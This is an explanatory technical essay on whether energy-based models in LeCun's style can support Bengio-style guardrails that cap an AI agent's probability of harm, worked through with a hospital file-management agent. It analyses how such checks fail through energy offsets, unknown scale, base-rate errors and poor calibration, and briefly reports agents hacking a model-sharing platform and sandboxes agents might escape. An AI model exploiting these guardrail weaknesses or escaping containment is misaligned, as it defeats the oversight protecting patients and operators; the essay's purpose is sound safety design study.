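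LeCun proposes predicting less detail. In his joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each observation into an abstract representation, and a predictor estimates the representation of what comes next. The energy measures the prediction error. For the hospital's computers, a useful representation might track which records have backups and leave out the exact timing of log entries. But if the encoder leaves out a fact that matters for safety, a check that uses only the representation can't account for it.

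### Four uses of a model

In their 2006 tutorial, LeCun and colleagues distinguish four uses of a model, which place different demands on the energies.

| Use | Question | What training has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which y fits x best? | The correct answer has the lowest energy |
| Ranking | Does y₁ or y₂ fit x better? | The energies put all the answers in the right order |
| Detection | Does this y fit x? | The energy rises as the fit gets worse |
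| Conditional density estimation | How probable is each y, given x? | The differences between energies are exactly right |

Conditional density estimation is for output that goes to a human decision maker or a separately built system. In slides for the tutorial, LeCun and colleagues call this application "feeding a decision-making system".

Energies alone aren't enough for a fixed threshold on the probability of harm, because they are uncalibrated. LeCun and colleagues explain that energies come in arbitrary units, so an energy of 5 may mean quite different things in two models. They write that the only consistent way to calibrate energies is to turn those of all possible outputs into a normalized probability distribution.

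Even then, the result depends on how the model was trained. With a margin of 1, the hinge loss is zero for energy gaps of both 1.1 and 40, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much more likely one answer is than another. LeCun and colleagues accept this limitation and say it doesn't matter if the model only has to make a decision.

A guardrail with a fixed limit on the probability of harm needs conditional density estimation, because people choose the limit C without reference to the model's energies. So by LeCun's classification, Bengio's guardrail is an application that requires probabilities. LeCun's advice to avoid probabilities in other applications is a reason to look for a different kind of safety check.

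Dawid and LeCun suggest a way to do without calibration. They concede that without probabilities, uncertainty is harder to understand and different models' outputs can't be compared. To avoid the second problem, they recommend an architecture whose components don't have to pass such outputs to one another.

Another option is to treat the safety check as detection, which already uses a cut-off on energy. A face detector computes the energy of the label "face" for part of an image and reports a face if the energy is below a threshold. LeCun and colleagues note that builders generally don't know the right threshold when they build the system. At one setting, their own detector found 83% of the faces in a standard collection of images, with 0.5 false alarms per image. A more lenient setting raised these figures to 88% and 1.28.

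Designers could build a guardrail in the same way, by training a model to give higher energies to more dangerous actions and then tuning the cut-off on labelled examples. This might give an acceptable error rate on similar cases, but the cut-off would be in units of energy, and the designers would still need a way to relate it to a 1% chance of harm.

### Safety costs inside a planner

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, proposes making safety part of planning. His system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. Some of the costs measure progress on the task, and others, called guardrail costs, penalize unsafe states.

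Suppose the hospital's agent has to free some disk space, and the designers require every patient record to exist in at least two copies at all times. A perception module first estimates the current state, including which files exist and where. For each sequence of actions that the planner considers, a world model predicts the state after the first action, then uses that prediction to work out the state after the second, and so on:

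next state = World model(current state, action).

The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail costs apply to every predicted state along the way, so in the simplest version the planner minimizes

total cost = task cost(final state) + sum of guardrail costs(all predicted states).

Say the task cost is 1 for every 100 gigabytes still to be freed, and the guardrail cost is 100 for each predicted state in which some record has fewer than two copies. The planner considers three plans:

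| Plan | Guardrail cost after step 1 | Guardrail cost after step 2 | Task cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old backups, then make a compressed copy | 100 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| Make a compressed copy, then delete the old backups | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The planner makes the copy first. The first two plans end in the same state, so a safety check on the final state alone couldn't distinguish between them. Their guardrail costs differ because deleting the backups first leaves only one copy of the records for a while.

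The planner doesn't need a probability to make this choice, just as the robot doesn't need one to choose between left and right. It also finds the safer order of steps by itself. Bengio's guardrail checks an action after the agent has proposed it, so if the guardrail rejects the deletion, the agent still has to find another plan. This is probably the best argument for building safety into the planner, although a designer could also give the planner a limit on the probability of harm.

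LeCun notes that the method is identical to model predictive control, a standard engineering technique. The planner can use various search methods, including gradient-based optimization and graph search. Dawid and LeCun say the main difference from ordinary model predictive control is that the system learns its world model.

For longer tasks, LeCun proposes planning at several levels of detail. In his example, someone in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The higher-level plan is to go to the airport and catch a flight, while the lower-level plan covers getting down to the street and finding a taxi. Guardrail costs apply at every level, so a plan that looks safe in outline must still satisfy the guardrails when the planner fills in the details.

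### Planning when the outcome is uncertain

In the table, the world model can predict exactly what each action will do. In practice, the agent might be unable to predict whether a new copy will be readable. LeCun handles this with latent variables, which represent what can't be determined from the available information. In Dawid and LeCun's example of a self-driving car, latent variables can represent the possible behaviour of other drivers.

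The planner can sample values of the latent variables or go through a set of them, and then plan for the average case or the worst case. Suppose the world model simulates copying and then deleting 1,000 times, and in four of the simulations the new copy is corrupt. Deleting the old backups then leaves some records with only one good copy, at a guardrail cost of 100. The average total cost of the plan is

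1 + 0.004 × 100 = 1.4.

That is less than the cost of 5 for doing nothing, so an average-case planner makes the copy and deletes the backups. A worst-case planner gives the plan a cost of 101, so it does nothing.

The average includes a probability estimate, since four violations in 1,000 simulations suggest a 0.4% chance of breaking the two-copy rule. Dawid and LeCun explain that drawing latent variables from a probability distribution makes the model probabilistic, while choosing them from a set of possibilities only makes it non-deterministic. LeCun's design therefore allows risk estimates, even though he recommends abandoning probabilistic models in favour of energy-based ones. The worst-case version doesn't need probabilities, but somebody has to decide which possibilities to include. If the set includes every conceivable failure, the planner may never find an acceptable action.

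### The fixed costs and the critic

The planner can only simulate a limited number of steps, but some harms take longer to appear. LeCun (2022) divides the cost module into an intrinsic cost, which designers build in and training can't change, and a trainable critic, which predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. If the hospital's agent plans an hour ahead and a missing backup will only matter next month, the agent has to rely on the critic to predict that harm.

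Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the intrinsic cost as a measure of immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The agent's ultimate goal is to minimize this cost over the long run. According to Dawid and LeCun, changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people.

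LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that learning can't gradually weaken it. In his 2022 position paper, he writes that this prevents "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The forum post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which criticizes the design, quotes this passage. Fixing the cost protects the definition of what the agent should avoid, but the critic's predictions and the world model can still be wrong because the system learns both.

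### Safety by construction

LeCun claims that guardrail objectives can make AI systems "safe by construction". He contrasts this with large language models, whose developers rely on fine-tuning to make them behave well. In his 2024 lecture, he argues that if each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, then for an answer of n tokens,

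P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With e = 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct. The arithmetic is the same as for a guardrail that allows a fixed risk at every step. But LeCun's formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that a model never recovers from a mistake, so it isn't a good description of a system that can check and revise its answer.

The planner avoids this problem by considering whole sequences of actions and discarding the bad ones before it acts. For its choice to be safe, the world model has to predict the relevant consequences, the costs have to cover the harm, and the search has to find a safe plan. Under those conditions, a large enough guardrail cost gives every unsafe plan a higher total cost than a safe alternative. However, designers may not be able to write costs that cover all the harms they care about.

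LeCun's list of unsolved problems includes planning under uncertainty, learning the cost modules, and planning with inaccurate world models, where the challenge is to prevent bad plans in parts of the space that the model hasn't learned well. His guarantee is therefore conditional, much like Bengio's theorems, which require the true theory to be among the candidate theories. But Bengio and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of harm from their assumptions, while LeCun's lecture gives no such bound.

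### LeCun's statements in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which develops world models. On its website, AMI Labs says that these models will let agents plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". It lists industrial process control, robotics and health care among the areas where it wants to apply the models. The website doesn't explain how the guardrails will work or describe a working system that uses them.

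In the *Daedalus* conversation, LeCun explains how a system with a world model can plan by optimization, but guardrails don't come up. He also says that future AI systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. He is interested in curiosity, where an agent tries an action because it can't predict the outcome and could improve its model by finding out. A safety check would also need to predict reliability, so that it could stop the agent from trying such an action on a live patient database.

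In a June talk, LeCun said that AMI's approach could produce systems that anticipate the results of their actions and plan, but he cautioned, "It's not going to happen next year" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026).

Some parts of the design have more evidence behind them than others. In the 2024 lecture, LeCun reported good results for JEPA models at recognizing images and actions in videos, but these experiments didn't test guardrail costs. He said training a hierarchical version on "toy planning problems" was still in progress. Control engineers already build planners with safety constraints, but some of these, such as the vehicle planner by Ono and colleagues, constrain the probability of failure. They are evidence that safety can be built into a planner, but not that the planner can do without probabilities.

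LeCun's most recent comments are about containment. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed him about incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, which are restricted environments meant to keep agents away from outside systems. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, so it doesn't need to estimate the harm from each action. But LeCun's 2024 plan for alignment was to develop safe objectives through trial and error in sandboxed systems, so his approach also depends on developers building sandboxes that agents can't escape.

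## Whether a cut-off on energy can match a cut-off on probability

A guardrail of Bengio's kind needs a fixed limit on risk, unlike a planner that only compares plans. A designer who already has an energy-based model might try to put the limit on the energy, as builders of face detectors do. The guardrail would then reject a proposed action if the energy of "harm" for that action was below a cut-off T, because a low energy means that harm fits the situation well.

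This rule can replace the absolute threshold C only if some value of T gives the same decisions as C for every action in every context. Elementary algebra with the Gibbs distribution shows when such a value exists. (The energies in the examples are invented.)

### The offset

Suppose the hospital's agent proposes two actions, and β = 1.

| Action | Energy of harm | Energy of no harm | Energy gap | P(harm) |
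|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete a log file | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.8% |
| B: move a database | 6 | 5 | 1 | 26.9% |

With T = 5, the guardrail rejects A and admits B, even though B is about fifteen times as likely to do harm. Setting T to 3 admits both actions, and setting it to 7 rejects both. A 10% limit on the probability of harm would admit A and reject B, but no value of T does this.

The problem is that energies have an arbitrary offset. Let c(x, a) be any function of the context and the action, and add it to both energies:

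E′(h, x, a) = E(h, x, a) + c(x, a), where h is "harm" or "no harm".

The factor exp(−β c(x, a)) cancels in the Gibbs formula, as the extra 100 did in the earlier example, so the probability of harm doesn't change. But the energy of harm changes by c(x, a), which can move it across the cut-off. For example, subtracting 2 from both energies of action B gives 4 and 3. The risk is still 26.9%, but the guardrail now rejects B.

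Because c can differ for every action, the same probabilities and the same T are compatible with any list of decisions. For any action, some values of c put the energy of harm above T, so the action is admitted, and others put it below T, so the action is rejected. A designer who knew a model's harm probabilities perfectly therefore still couldn't tell which actions a cut-off on its energies would block.

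Training usually doesn't remove the offset. The hinge loss depends only on differences between energies, so it doesn't fix their individual values. Neither does the likelihood loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. LeCun and colleagues point out that this loss stays the same if all the energies for a given x shift by the same amount, so the correct answer can have a different energy for each x. They conclude that judging an answer by its energy requires considering the energies of all the other answers. Dawid and LeCun also note, in an example where a model learns y = x², that the training data don't determine a unique energy function.

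The offset could therefore depend on anything in the context. If a network produced higher energies for actions that involve more files, the guardrail would be more likely to allow large deletions, whatever their risk.

### Energies with a fixed zero

A designer can remove the offset by fixing one of the two energies. In the simplest face detector that LeCun and colleagues describe, the energy of "no face" is a constant, which also serves as the cut-off T. A guardrail could likewise use a learned energy for "harm" and a constant for "no harm". The energy of harm would then differ from the energy gap only by a constant, so a cut-off on either could produce the same decisions.

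However, a cut-off at T would only limit the probability of harm to 50%, because the gap is zero when the energy of harm equals T. To enforce a limit of 1%, the guardrail has to reject every action whose energy of harm is below T + 4.6/β, so the designer still needs to know β.

Another option is a loss function that pins both energies down. The square-square loss is

loss = E(correct answer)² + max( 0, m − E(wrong answer) )².

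It pulls the energy of the correct answer towards zero and pushes the energy of the wrong answer up to at least m. LeCun and colleagues say it suits only energies that can't be negative, such as distances.

For a yes-or-no harm event, it's possible to work out where this training leads. Suppose a fraction p of all actions of some kind do harm, and the model can give that kind of action any energies it needs. "Harm" is then the correct answer in a fraction p of the cases and the wrong answer in the rest, so its energy E contributes an average loss of

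p E² + (1 − p)(m − E)²,

for E between 0 and m. This is smallest at E = (1 − p)m. With m = 1, the energy of harm would be 0.982 for action A and 0.731 for action B, and a cut-off of T = 0.99 would be equivalent to C = 1%.

So a cut-off on energy can match a cut-off on probability, and it does here because training has turned the energy into an estimate of the probability. With m = 1, the energy of harm is the estimated probability of no harm. A designer who didn't know this and applied the Gibbs formula with β = 1 would calculate a 27.6% probability of harm for action A instead of 1.8%. The cut-off also requires very accurate energies, since risks of 0.1% and 1% differ by only 0.009 in energy.

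When energies have a fixed zero, their overall level can show that no answer fits, and normalizing removes that information. Suppose a model has learned to give a low energy to at least one answer in every familiar situation, and an unusual action then gets energies of 40 for harm and 36 for no harm. The Gibbs formula gives a risk of 1.8%, the same as for action A, which hides the poor fit of both answers. LeCun and colleagues raise a similar concern about normalized models, which divide all the probability among the answers they contain. Designers often have to add a "background model" that takes some of the probability to deal with unforeseen inputs. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, mention that researchers already use energy-based models to detect inputs unlike the training data. A guardrail could use the overall level of the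 energies as a warning alongside a limit on the probability of harm, although the warning wouldn't show how likely harm is.

### The scale

The energy gap doesn't have an offset problem, because subtracting one energy from the other eliminates c(x, a). Rearranging the formula for the log-odds gives the cut-off on the gap that corresponds to C:

P(H = 1 | x, a) > C exactly when energy gap < (1/β) × log( (1 − C) / C ).

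For C = 1%, the logarithm is about 4.6, so a guardrail that rejects every action with a gap below 4.6/β makes the same decisions as one with a 1% limit on the probability of harm. The designer needs to know β to set this cut-off.

| True β | Risk at a gap of 4 | Gap at which the risk is 1% | Highest risk that a cut-off of 4.6 admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 11.9% | 9.2 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 4.6 | 1% |
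| 2 | 0.03% | 2.3 | 0.01% |

Suppose a designer assumes β = 1 and sets the cut-off at 4.6. If β is really ½, the guardrail allows actions with a risk of up to 9.1%, and 25 independent actions at that level have about a 91% chance of causing harm at least once. If β is really 2, the guardrail rejects everything with a risk above 0.01%, including many actions the designer meant to allow.

A lower bound on β is enough for safety. If the designer knows only that β is at least 0.8, a cut-off of 5.75 keeps the risk of every admitted action below 1%. This makes the guardrail somewhat less useful, because if β is actually 1, it will reject any action with a risk above about 0.3%.

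### Why the loss function matters

What a designer can know about β depends on how the model learned its energies. The hinge loss doesn't provide the necessary information, even with unlimited data. Suppose again that a fraction p of actions of some kind do harm, and that training can give this kind of action any energy gap g. With a margin m, each harmless case contributes max(0, m − g) to the loss, and each harmful case contributes max(0, m + g). For gaps between −m and m, the average is

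p(m + g) + (1 − p)(m − g) = m − (1 − 2p)g.

If p is below 50%, the average falls as the gap grows to m. Beyond m, the harmless cases contribute nothing and the harmful cases contribute more and more, so the average rises. The best gap is therefore m for every harm rate between 0 and 50%.

With a margin of 1, ideal training would give the same gap of 1 to both action A, which does harm 1.8% of the time, and action B, which does harm 26.9% of the time. No value of β can turn that one gap into both probabilities. Real training on limited data would produce more varied gaps, but there is no reason to expect the hinge loss to make them track the probabilities of harm.

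A ranking loss preserves more information, but not enough to set a fixed cut-off. If the loss depends only on whether the more dangerous action has the smaller gap, then gaps of 4 and 1 for A and B give the same loss as 8 and 2, or 14 and 11. The second pair doubles the original gaps, and the third adds 10 to them. Either change moves the gap at which the risk reaches 1% without changing the order of the actions.

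The likelihood loss does fix the scale. With β = 1, it equals log(1 + exp(g)) for a harmful case and log(1 + exp(−g)) for a harmless one. The average is

p log(1 + exp(g)) + (1 − p) log(1 + exp(−g)).

The derivative of the loss with respect to g is p minus the model's probability of harm. The loss is therefore smallest when the model's probability equals the true harm rate, which happens at a gap of log((1 − p)/p). This gap is 4 for action A and 1 for action B. Training with a different β would change the gaps but not the product of β and the gap, so the probabilities would be the same as long as the guardrail uses the β from training.

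Margin losses and likelihood partly overlap. LeCun and colleagues list the log loss as a margin loss, a "soft" version of the hinge loss, but when there are only two possible answers, it is identical to the likelihood loss with β = 1. If the energy is also a linear function of the model's parameters, the method is ordinary logistic regression. So for a yes-or-no harm event, a designer can get probabilities within LeCun's energy-based framework by choosing this loss.

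However, likelihood training needs enough examples of harm. Suppose the training data contain 50 actions of some kind, all harmless. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, which drives the estimated risk towards zero. But if the true risk were 1%, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no harm in 50 cases. Dawid and LeCun make a related objection to maximum likelihood, which they say pushes the difference between the energies of the training data and those of nearby points towards infinity unless modellers add a prior or limit the parameters. The gaps then depend partly on how strong the designers make that prior or limit.

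The scale can also differ between parts of an energy. In speech recognition, some probabilities cover only a few transitions and vary much less than the probabilities of the sounds, so they have little influence on the result. LeCun and colleagues report that practitioners often raise these probabilities to a power to give them more weight. With energies, a designer can multiply any part by an arbitrary coefficient without justifying the break in normalization, which they consider an advantage.

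This freedom can cause problems for a guardrail. Suppose the energy gap is the sum of one term for file permissions and another for the state of the backups. One action gets 2 + 2 and another gets 4 + 0, so with β = 1 both have a correctly estimated risk of 1.8%. If a designer doubles the backup term, the gaps become 6 and 4. The actions are still equally dangerous, but no single value of β can give both of them the right probability.

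### A shift in only one energy

Adding the same amount to both energies does not change the gap between them, but adding to only one does. This matters when the training data contain more or less harm than the guardrail will encounter in use.

Gutmann and colleagues explain what logistic regression learns from two separate sets of examples. If the examples in one set follow a distribution p and those in the other follow q, then with enough data, and after correcting for the sizes of the sets, the best classifier returns log p − log q. Nobody has to tell the classifier to calculate this ratio, because it follows from the loss. With harmful actions in one set and harmless ones in the other, Bayes' rule gives

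log-odds of harm = log-ratio + log( base rate / (1 − base rate) ),

where the base rate is the overall share of actions that do harm.

Suppose the log-ratio for action A is 0.6 and 1% of all actions do harm. The log-odds are then 0.6 − 4.6 = −4, which is a risk of 1.8%. If the designers train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and forget the −4.6 that accounts for the base rate, the guardrail computes a risk of about 65% for the same action. The mistake doesn't change the ranking of actions, so a test of ranking wouldn't reveal it.

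Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021) study the same kind of shift in image recognition in *Energy Aligning for Biased Models*. They found that a model trained on many images of some classes and few of others tends to give the rare classes higher energies. Their method adds a constant to each rare class's score to bring its energy into line with the common classes. This improved accuracy on test images in which all classes were equally frequent, but it would be a mistake in a guardrail if harm really is rare. Making "harm" and "no harm" equally likely on average would raise the estimated risk of action A from 1.8% to about 65%.

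### Many possible futures

An energy-based world model may not score "harm" and "no harm" at all. It may instead score whole outcomes y, such as the complete state of the hospital's files tomorrow, and leave the designers to say which outcomes are harmful. The probability of harm is then the total probability of those outcomes:

P(H = 1 | x, a) = Z_harm / Z_all.

Z_harm is the sum of exp(−β E(y, x, a)) over the harmful outcomes, and Z_all is the same sum over all outcomes. The risk is therefore Z_harm / Z_all, a ratio of two normalizing constants. Zhao and colleagues derive the probability of an image class in the same way, by adding up the weights of all possible images with that label and dividing by the total for all labels. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues also sum over futures. For an agent in a fully observed environment, they multiply the probability of each next state by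 the probability that the state is harmful, then add up the results to get the risk of an action.

Suppose there is one safe outcome with energy 0 and β = 1. If there is also one harmful outcome with energy 5, the risk is

exp(−5) / (1 + exp(−5)) ≈ 0.7%.

Now suppose that a different action could lead to any of 1,000 harmful outcomes, each with energy 8. In each of them, the hospital loses a different patient's record. Every one of these outcomes is less likely than the single outcome with energy 5, but the total risk is

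1,000 exp(−8) / (1 + 1,000 exp(−8)) ≈ 25%.

The lowest energy among the harmful outcomes is 5 for the first action and 8 for the second. A guardrail that rejects actions when this energy is below 6 therefore rejects the first action, which has a 0.7% risk of harm, and allows the second, which has a 25% risk.

Dawid and LeCun write that when an energy-based model contains hidden variables, modellers usually just find the value with the lowest energy, because adding up the contributions of all the values takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. The two methods agree in the limit of very large β, where the lowest-energy outcome receives almost all the probability. The shortcut may be harmless for a planner looking for one good plan, but in a guardrail it leaves out every way harm could happen except the one with the lowest energy.

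The correct replacement for the lowest energy is the free energy:

F_harm = −(1/β) log( Σ exp(−β E(y, x, a)) ), summed over the harmful outcomes.

The 1,000 outcomes with energy 8 have a combined energy of 8 − log 1,000, or about 1.1. Treating 1.1 as the energy of "harm" and 0 as the energy of "no harm" gives the correct risk of 25%.

The free energy also doesn't depend on how finely the model divides the outcomes. If the model had a single outcome, "a record is lost", with a risk of 25%, its energy would be 1.1. Splitting this outcome into 1,000 equally likely versions, one for each patient, would raise the energy of each version to 8 but leave the free energy at 1.1. A guardrail based on the lowest energy would become more lenient just because the world model had become more detailed.

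The risk also depends on the number of safe outcomes. With 1,000 safe outcomes at energy 0 instead of one, the 1,000 harmful outcomes at energy 8 would have a total probability of only 0.03%.

Uncertainty about β matters more here than it does for a single energy gap, because β now also affects the ranking of the actions. The action with 1,000 harmful outcomes is the more dangerous one at β = 1 but the less dangerous one at β = 3, because 1,000 exp(−24) is smaller than exp(−15). The order switches at β ≈ 2.3, so a designer who doesn't know β can't tell which action is safer.

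The difficulty of computing the sums depends on the structure of the energy. If the energy is a sum of terms that each involve only a few variables, and these variables form a chain, an algorithm can reuse intermediate results. LeCun and colleagues give a small example with 24 possible configurations and four terms. Evaluating every configuration separately takes 96 calculations of a term, but reusing results reduces this to 16, and the saving grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The same procedure can find the lowest energy or compute the sum, so for chains like this, finding only the lowest energy saves little computation. If the variables form loops, the procedure may give only an approximate answer, and for some models LeCun and colleagues see no alternative to sampling.

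Even an exact sum covers only the outcomes that the model represents. If the model has no outcome in which the backup system's encryption key is lost, that danger adds nothing to Z_harm. LeCun and colleagues warn that every normalization is a chance to mishandle unforeseen events. But a guardrail that searches for the lowest harmful energy can't find the missing outcome either.

### The posterior's normalizing constant

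Bengio's guardrails average or search over theories, and the posterior over these theories also has a normalizing constant. It is the sum over all theories of each theory's prior times the probability of the data under that theory. Some of the 2024 rules don't need this constant.

The three theories about the backups had posteriors of 90%, 8% and 2% and harm probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 20%. Suppose the software hasn't normalized the posterior, so its weights for the theories are 0.9%, 0.08% and 0.02%. These have the right proportions but add up to 1% instead of 100%.

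| Rule | Estimate with the posterior | Estimate with unnormalized weights |
|---|---|---|
| Theory with the largest product (Proposition 3.3) | 20% | 20% |
| Highest risk among plausible theories, α = 0.05 (Proposition 4.5) | 2% | 2% |
| Weak bound, δ = 5% (Proposition 4.3) | 24% | 0.24% |
| Average | 0.65% | 0.0065% |

The constant doesn't affect which theory has the largest product, so Proposition 3.3 works without it. In Proposition 4.5, the guardrail compares weights only with sums of other weights, so the constant cancels. In both cases, the weights only help to select a theory, and the final estimate is the probability of harm under that theory.

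The weak bound and the average both use the weights directly, so an error in the normalizing constant changes the estimate by the same factor. With C = 1%, a guardrail using the weak bound would reject the deletion if the weights were correctly normalized, but allow it if they were unnormalized. With the same unnormalized weights, a guardrail using the average would allow an action with an average risk of 50%, because it would estimate the risk at 0.5%.

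The rule in Proposition 4.5 still needs one normalized quantity, the prior of the true theory, because its guarantee depends on that prior. With α = 0.05, the correct prior of 1/3 gives the 85% confidence found earlier. If a designer instead used an unnormalized prior weight of 1 for each theory, the formula would give 95%. The guardrail would make the same decisions, but the designer would be too confident in them.

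The cancellation also does not make the rule easy to compute. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

### Each theory's own constant

In the 2024 paper, every theory is a probability distribution over observations by definition, so its predictions already sum to one. If a designer used energy-based models as theories, each theory τ would have its own normalizing constant:

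P(z | τ) = exp(−E_τ(z)) / Z_τ,

where z is an observation and β = 1. For n independent observations, the logarithm of the probability of the data is

−(sum of the energies of the observations) − n log Z_τ.

The constant therefore counts once for every observation. It differs between theories, unlike the posterior's constant, so it doesn't usually cancel when the guardrail compares them.

Gutmann and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a bell curve of width σ, whose energy is x²/(2σ²). Widening the curve lowers the energy of every observation, but it also increases the normalizing constant, which offsets this advantage. Without the constant, the best fit has infinite width, whatever the data.

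A guardrail that left out these constants would favour vague theories. Suppose two theories describe how many minutes early or late the hospital's nightly backup finishes. Under the first, the disk is healthy and the typical deviation is 1 minute; under the second, the disk is failing and the typical deviation is 10 minutes. If the disk is healthy, the average energy per night is 0.5 under the healthy-disk theory and 0.005 under the failing-disk theory.

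After 20 nights, the energies alone favour the failing-disk theory by a factor of exp(9.9), or about 20,000. But its normalizing constant is ten times the healthy-disk theory's, which lowers its relative log-likelihood by log 10 ≈ 2.3 every night. With the constants included, the data favour the healthy-disk theory by a factor of about exp(36). Leaving the constants out would make the guardrail too cautious here, but too lenient if the vaguer theory were the one that predicted no harm.

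Much smaller errors can also matter. Suppose the constants of two theories differ by 0.1 in log Z, so one is about 10% larger than the other, and the designer ignores the difference. After 1,000 observations, the odds between the theories are off by a factor of exp(100), or about 10^43. An estimate of Z that is off by 10% causes the same problem. To keep the distortion below a factor of 2 over 1,000 observations, the designer would need to know the ratio of the two constants to within 0.07%.

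Whether such an error changes the guardrail's decisions depends on how strongly the data distinguish between the theories. In the earlier example of the nightly log entry, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the theories was 1.76, so an error of 0.1 would only slightly slow the rise of the true theory's posterior. But theories that disagree mainly about rare disasters may have a divergence close to zero on ordinary days. If two such theories start with equal probability and the error counts against the true one, its posterior falls below 1% after 46 observations. With α = 0.01, the guardrail then drops the true theory, even though the data contain almost no evidence against it.

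In special cases, the theories' constants cancel. For example, bell curves with the same width but different centres have the same constant. LeCun and colleagues call this case "trivial", because training can ignore a constant that doesn't depend on the parameters. A designer could restrict the theories to such families, but then the guardrail couldn't consider theories that predict different amounts of variation, such as the two about the disk.

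### Yes-or-no queries

None of this means that a guardrail has to normalize over every possible future. A model can learn the energies of "harm" and "no harm" directly from the context and the action, without representing outcomes in between. Its normalizing constant is then a sum of two terms, and the probability of harm is

P(H = 1 | x, a) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × energy gap)).

Training on yes-or-no labels can also account for harm that is spread over many possible outcomes. Suppose 25% of deletions of a certain kind lose a patient's record, nearly always a different patient's. All these losses have the same label in the training data, H = 1, so likelihood training leads to a gap of log 3 ≈ 1.1. This is the free energy from the example with 1,000 harmful outcomes, but the model has learned it without summing over outcomes.

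However, the model needs examples of harm, or some other way to learn how likely harm is. For a disaster that has never happened, a guardrail may have to work out how it could come about, which again means considering many possible futures. Normalizing is easy for the 2026 Predictor, which assigns a probability to one statement at a time, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that averaging exactly over all the unobserved facts that could affect the answer is intractable. Their proposed system instead generates a small set of relevant statements, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely they are, and averages over samples. A sample that misses an important route to harm can make the estimate too low, even though the probabilities of "true" and "false" still sum to one.

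For this reason, they say software should leave a margin when it compares an estimate with a threshold (Claim 4.18). For example, if the estimate is within 0.2 percentage points of the posterior probability, an estimate below 0.8% is enough to show that the posterior probability is below 1%. An energy-based guardrail could also apply a margin, but only after converting the error in its energies into an error in probability, which again requires β.

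With a relative threshold, some errors in the energies cancel. The rise in log-odds is

rise = β × (energy gap if the system abstains − energy gap if it releases the answer).

Each gap is the difference between two energies for the same output, so offsets cancel. Any error that multiplies the odds by the same factor in both cases, such as leaving out the base rate, also cancels.

But the designer still has to know the scale, β. Suppose the gap is 6 if the system abstains and 4 if it releases the answer, and κ = log 10 ≈ 2.3. With β = 1, the rise is 2 and the guardrail releases the answer. With β = 2, the rise is 4, so releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 55, and the guardrail withholds it.

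## Whether energies can be converted into risk estimates after training

A cut-off on the energy gap works if the designers know β, which they may be able to measure after training. This suggests a compromise between Bengio's approach and LeCun's, in which the planner uses the energies directly and the designers convert them into probabilities only for the guardrail's harm check. They can fit the conversion to labelled cases or compute it by sampling. They can also skip the conversion and choose the cut-off based on how many harmful actions it lets through.

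### Fitting a conversion to labelled cases

One common method is Platt scaling. Designers freeze the trained model, collect actions whose outcomes they know, and fit a logistic regression with the energy gap as its only input:

log-odds of harm = b − a × (energy gap).

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compare methods of this kind in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They choose a and b to maximize the likelihood of labels the model didn't see in training. The scale a acts as β, and the shift b corrects errors that affect only one of the two energies, such as a wrong base rate.

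*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with b = 0. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective for image and document classifiers, but a guardrail may need the shift that b provides. The earlier model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions gave one action log-odds of 0.6 when the action's true risk was 1.8%. Dividing 0.6 by a positive temperature can't make it negative, so temperature scaling would leave the estimate above 50%. Platt scaling can correct it with b = −4.6.

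If the relationship isn't a straight line, designers can use isotonic regression, which divides the gaps into intervals and assigns each interval its observed harm frequency, while requiring that the frequency never rise as the gap grows. The method needs enough labelled cases in each interval.

With enough representative labels, these methods can produce calibrated estimates, but they can't separate actions that have the same energy gap. Under the hinge loss, for example, actions A and B had the same gap, although their risks were 1.8% and 26.9%. If A is 99 times as common as B in the labelled cases, the best conversion assigns both a risk of 2.1%. That is the correct average for actions with this gap, but a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow B.

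### Labels near the threshold

The conversion has to be accurate near the guardrail's threshold, where harm is rare. Among 1,000 labelled actions with a true risk of 1%, about 10 will do harm, but the count could easily be 5 or 15 by chance. To show with 95% confidence that a group of actions has a risk below 1%, designers need 299 cases with no harm, because 0.99^299 is about 5%. A limit of 0.04% per step keeps the risk of a 25-step task under 1%, but showing that actions meet this limit takes about 7,500 cases with no harm.

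Platt scaling needs fewer labels near the threshold because it also uses labels from riskier actions, where harm is common. But this assumes that the same line holds near the threshold. Suppose the energies are correct with β = 1, except that 2% of all actions also do harm through a fault that doesn't affect the energies. The designers have plenty of labels at gaps of 0 and 2 and fit a line through those points.

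| Energy gap | True risk | Risk according to the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| 4.6 | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 2.0% | 0.06% |

The fit is perfect wherever there are labels. At C = 1%, the guardrail allows every action with a gap above 4.9, although each has a risk of at least 2%.

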